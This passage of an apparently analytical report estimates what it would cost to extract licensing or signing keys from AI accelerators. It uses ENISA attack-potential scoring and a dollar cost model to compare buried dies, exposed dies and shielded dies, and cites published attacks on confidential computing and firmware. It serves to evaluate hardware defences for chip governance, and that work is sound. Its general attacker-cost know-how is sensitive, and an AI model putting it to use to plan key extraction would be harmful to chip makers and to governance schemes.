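*TEE.fail* also defeated protections on Nvidia GPUs without trying to read a GPU's memory. Nvidia's confidential computing needs a CPU with its own protections because the CPU runs the software that sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU. Chuang and colleagues had extracted an Intel key, so they could forge the CPU's reports. They then presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, and the customer's checks passed even though the workload ran without protection.

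The attack left the GPU's signing key and its HBM untouched, so it wouldn't directly break a licensing scheme that the accelerator enforces without trusting the processor. It could still be a problem for verification if an inspector accepts a genuine report without confirming which machine sent it. The inspector would need a way to tie the report to a particular chip and to the work that chip is doing.

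If an attacker can get a secret by several independent routes, the cost of the attack is that of the cheapest one:

cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Burying a key under another die makes optical attacks harder, and perhaps a few others. If the test port remains open, or the key passes through memory on the board, the easiest attack may be no harder than before. A maker would do better to close the easiest remaining route, and repeat this until the physical attacks that stacking hinders are among the easiest left.

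In some products, the easiest route for an attacker is software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret behind the signed reports of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors without opening the package or attaching any hardware. They used a flaw in the way the chip decrypts its firmware to run their own code on its built-in security processor. Faulty access controls in the circuit that manages the chip's fuses then let them read out the secret. Because their code ran on the chip itself, the attack would have worked just as well with another die on top.

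## What the stack adds to the cost of an attack

If a key can't leak through software, a test port or memory on the board, an attacker has to open the package. Burying the key in the stack then helps only as far as it increases the time, skill, equipment and other resources the attack needs. European security laboratories already compare attacks on smartcards by giving points for each of these resources, and they call the total the attack potential.

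The current edition of the method is version 2 of ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, based it on the Joint Interpretation Library's 2024 document of the same name. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 the applicable edition in December 2025. ENISA's online list of editions, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), dates the final file 16 December. The point values below come from the February 2025 text.

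The smartcard method can also apply to part of an accelerator. Under "smartcards and similar devices", the Commission's regulation also lists requirements for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip, which is roughly what a licensing or signing block would be. OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, written for an open-source root of trust, bases its attacker profile on the same method.

### How the scoring works

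Laboratories split each attack into two phases, score each one, and add the scores. The first phase, identification, is finding the attack and showing that it works. The second, exploitation, is repeating it on another chip. Under the rules, laboratories assume that a different person does this by following the first attacker's instructions.

| Factor | Points for finding / repeating the attack |
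|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to a few individuals 9/not practical |
| Number of chips | under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
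| Package preparation | low effort 0/0; medium 1/2; high 2/4 |
| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke tools 7/8 |
| Special samples | not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (finding only) |

Knowledge of the target depends on how closely the maker guards the information the attacker needs. Special samples are chips with known keys or with some defences switched off. ENISA uses purchase price as a guide for classifying equipment. Standard tools cost up to €10,000, specialised tools up to €200,000, and bespoke tools more.

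A higher total means that the chip resists stronger attackers. A total of 15 or less earns no rating, 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 is Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 is Moderate, and 31 or more is High. CENELEC's *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for smartcard platforms, is aligned with the Moderate and High levels. If any factor is "not practical", meaning that the attack would be of no use to the attacker, the chip automatically rates High against that attack.

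### What the rules give for a stacked package

A maker who wants credit for the package has to include it in the product under evaluation. ENISA counts stacked dies as part of the package. The laboratory can then add up to 2 points for finding the attack and up to 4 for repeating it. These points cover all the work to get through the package, so the laboratory doesn't count time or tools for that step again elsewhere.

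ENISA illustrates the rule with three invented products. All contain the same vulnerable chip, and the attacker uses a laser to disturb it, for example to bypass an authentication check. The attack scores 18 points when the chip is bare or in a simple package, and 21 when the chip sits under another package but can work without that package. It scores 24 on the third product, where two chips are glued together and depend on each other, so the attacker has to separate them without damage and reconnect them through an interface board.

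The third product most closely resembles a buried die, but its score is one point short of Moderate. On this scale, a stack by itself can't raise a weak chip to the level that the draft smartcard standard requires.

The comparison isn't exact, because in these examples the laser disturbs the chip instead of reading it, and glue is easier to deal with than a hybrid bond. ENISA also considers methods for rating package preparation less mature than those for side-channel or fault attacks.

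### One key in four places

The same method can give a rough comparison of a buried key and an exposed one. Suppose the attacker wants to read a live key from a chip's registers, and each chip has its own key. Suppose also that the transistors are large enough for optical probing, which may not be true of a 2 nm die, and that the stack has two dies bonded face-to-back, as AMD's MI300 series probably does.

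The scores below are judgements, not results from an evaluation laboratory.

| Factor | Single flip-chip die | Top die of a stack | Buried die | Buried die with a working shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5/4 | 5/4 | 5/4 | 5/8 |
| Expertise | 5/4 | 5/4 | 5/4 | 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| Number of chips | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 1/2 |
| Package preparation | 0/0 | 0/0 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
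| Equipment | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 7/8 |
| **Total** | **29** | **29** | **35** | **50** |

Finding the key on a single die would probably take over a month, longer than Tajik and colleagues estimated for an FPGA, because an accelerator is larger and its owner can't load test circuits into it. Repeating the attack on a chip with the same layout should take less than a week. ENISA expects operators of advanced failure analysis tools to be experts, and a laser probing microscope probably costs enough to count as bespoke equipment. Package preparation adds nothing to the rating because ENISA puts flip chips attacked from the back in its lowest category.

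**Top die.** The attacker reaches this die in the same way, so the score doesn't change.

To probe a buried die, the attacker removes the upper die and reads the lower one through its back. This is high-effort preparation, which adds 6 points. This score applies only if the lower die still gets power and loads its key without the upper one. If the lower die needs a reply from the upper die first, a laboratory might reasonably call the attack not practical.

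Six points may also be too few for a hybrid bond. A laboratory could instead score the removal as ordinary attack steps, for a total of 42 points. That score assumes the steps require experts in several fields, several bespoke tools, more than ten chips to develop the method, and over a month for each repetition.

**Buried die with a shield.** Here the shield blocks light and detects cuts, and the chip checks it before loading the key. The attacker would need an ion beam to repair the shield, a microscope to read the key, and experts in both. Each mistake could erase a key, so the attacker would also use up more chips. The maker claims the shield as a security function, so defeating it earns additional points.

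A shield can add little area or delay. *iPROBE*, by Gao, Rahman and colleagues, describes design software that routes sensitive wires between two layers of shield wires. The shield wires carry signals that the chip already uses, and a comparator raises an alarm if an ion beam cuts one. In tests on encryption circuits, the shields could leave no sensitive wire exposed while adding about 3% to area and delay, but only against less precise ion beams. The researchers also built a single-die 65 nm test chip and attacked it only from the front. Their design doesn't address attacks that use light.

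Burying a die can make this kind of shield more effective. Gao and colleagues describe an ion beam's precision by its aspect ratio:

R = depth of the hole / diameter of the hole

At a depth-to-width ratio of 10, a hole through a 50 µm upper die would be at least 5 µm wide, and a wider hole is more likely to cut a shield wire. An attacker could start with a wide pit and finish with a narrow hole, but the pit would destroy more of the upper die's circuits.

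### How much the scores depend on the assumptions

The totals are less reliable than the differences between them. ENISA lets laboratories lower the equipment rating if attackers can rent the tool. Rating the microscope as specialised would take 4 points off each of the first three cases. If the attacker also found the key within a month and could repeat the attack within a day, each would lose another 3. The two exposed dies would then drop to 22 points (Enhanced-Basic) and the buried die to 28 (Moderate), but the gap between them would still be 6 points.

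All four scores also assume that the attacker doesn't need a chip with a known key. If the attack needs such a sample and the maker never lets one leave its premises, a laboratory would add as many as 9 points or rate the attack as not practical. Controlling samples could therefore raise the score more than burying the key.

Sharing a key between chips lowers the scores more than any of these changes. ENISA gives no points for repeating an attack once the attacker has extracted a master key common to all the chips. The exposed dies then score only 15, the buried die 17 and the shielded one 22. A laboratory might not accept totals this low, because ENISA also notes that an attack with bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate. But the reason for the drop is sound, since the attacker doesn't have to repeat the extraction on a second chip.

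### From points to dollars

Points don't convert directly into money. A simple model of the total cost is

total = F + n(D + L) / p

Here F is the cost of developing the attack, n is the number of chips the attacker wants to break, D is the price of a chip, and L is the laboratory cost per try. A chip survives preparation with probability p, so the attacker needs 1/p tries on average for each success.

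If a chip costs $30,000 and the laboratory time for each try costs $10,000, each try costs $40,000 in total. If nine in ten exposed dies survive, each success costs $40,000 / 0.9, or about $44,000, on top of F. If preparing a buried die takes three risky steps and 70% of chips survive each one, then p = 0.7³ = 0.343, and each success costs about $117,000, also on top of F.

*Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* gives a published price that helps in estimating F, about $250,000 for the laboratory set-up used on a card for storing cryptocurrency. The paper is by Donjon, the security team of Ledger, which sells rival products. A microscope for reading modern chips would probably cost more, and the team also mentions an extensive initial effort to characterise the chip, so $250,000 is a low estimate for an exposed die. The $1 million used below for a buried die is an assumption.

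| | Exposed die | Buried die |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Chance of survival | 0.9 | 0.343 |
| Each success, beyond development | $44,000 | $117,000 |
| One key shared by 10,000 chips, total | $294,000 | $1.12 million |
| Shared key, per chip | $29 | $112 |
| Separate keys for 10,000 chips, total | $445 million | $1.17 billion |
| Separate keys, per chip | $44,000 | $117,000 |

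In this model, burying a shared key multiplies the cost of the attack by less than four, while giving each chip its own key, even an exposed one, multiplies it by about 1,500. The exact ratio depends on the assumptions, but separate keys would add more to the cost at any plausible microscope price.

The survival rate matters most when the keys are separate. With practice, an attacker might raise the chance of surviving each step from 70% to 90%. That would raise p to 0.729 and lower the cost of each buried key to about $55,000, not much more than that of an exposed one. A shield that stopped 70% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed would reduce p to about 0.1 and raise the cost of each key to about $389,000.

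### What the attacker has left afterwards

The model includes the full price of every chip in the cost of the attack, even for chips that still work afterward. That makes sense if the attacker wants only a signing key, which is useful even if the chip is ruined.

An attacker who wants to unlock accelerators needs them to work again. Suppose that the owner already has the chips and that they are worthless while locked. Each try then gains, on average,

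p × V − L

where V is the value of an unlocked chip. If V is $30,000, an exposed key gains the attacker about $17,000 per try. Trying all 10,000 chips would cost $100 million in laboratory work and unlock about 9,000 of them, worth $270 million. Separate keys alone therefore might not stop an owner from unlocking a large cluster when the keys are in an exposed die.

Burying the keys could cut the attacker's average gain to about $290 per try at p = 0.343, even if the attacker keeps the upper die working. If the upper die contains the compute circuits, as in AMD's accelerators, an attacker who grinds it away destroys the circuits that the key would unlock. This is probably the best case for burying a key, but it requires separate keys and a target that has no value outside the chip. Burial gives much less protection to a shared key, or to a signing key that the attacker can use elsewhere.

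### Who could afford the attack

O'Gara and colleagues adopt a taxonomy that groups attackers by how much they will spend and how much they care about being caught. A minimally adversarial attacker spends little and strongly wants to avoid discovery. A covert attacker spends substantial sums but still wants to stay hidden. An open attacker spends very large sums and doesn't care who finds out.

The budgets in the next table are assumptions, chosen only to show the scale. The last two columns show how many separate keys each attacker could extract at the costs above.

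| Attacker | Assumed budget | Keys from exposed dies | Keys from buried dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | $500,000 | 5 | none |
| Criminal group | $5 million | about 100 | about 34 |
| Large company | $100 million | about 2,200 | about 850 |
| State | $2 billion | about 45,000 | about 17,000 |

Putting the key on a buried die makes extraction too expensive for the small firm, but the other attackers in the table can still afford to extract some keys, though fewer than before. If all the chips share one key, each of those attackers can afford to extract it. At $30,000 each, 10,000 accelerators are worth $300 million, so the $1.12 million attack would cost less than half a percent of the value of the chips it unlocks.

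Equipment and skilled operators can be hard to get even for an attacker with enough money. ENISA notes that few people can operate bespoke equipment well, that attackers may have to hire an operator along with the machine, and that manufacturers control most of the second-hand market. These obstacles probably limit a criminal group more than the price does. A large company can hire the right people, but it could lose customers and assets if someone reveals the attack. A state is the most likely of the four to attack openly, and it may already have suitable laboratories.

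Time is another limit, even for a state. At one try per day with a 34.3% chance of success, extracting 10,000 separate keys from buried dies would take 80 years with one instrument, or a little over three years with 25.

Regular check-ins could make a covert attack even harder. A chip on a laboratory bench can't answer location checks, so the verifier could stop trusting any chip that hasn't responded for several days. In a similar example from ENISA, an attack that takes a week isn't practical if a card's keys stop working within days of its reported loss. Check-ins wouldn't work for offline licensing, which doesn't expect the chip to be in contact, and a verifier would need a way to handle ordinary outages.

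An attacker will also compare the cost of breaking a chip with the cost of getting the same computing power another way. CNAS describes a smuggler who obtained 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, and says such a company typically costs a few thousand dollars to set up. Extracting a separate key from a buried die in each of those chips would cost about $281 million in the model, almost four times the chips' assumed price. O'Gara and colleagues warn that makers are producing more and more chips that have no governance mechanism. As long as a buyer can get enough of those, the price of an unrestricted chip limits what an unlocked one is worth.
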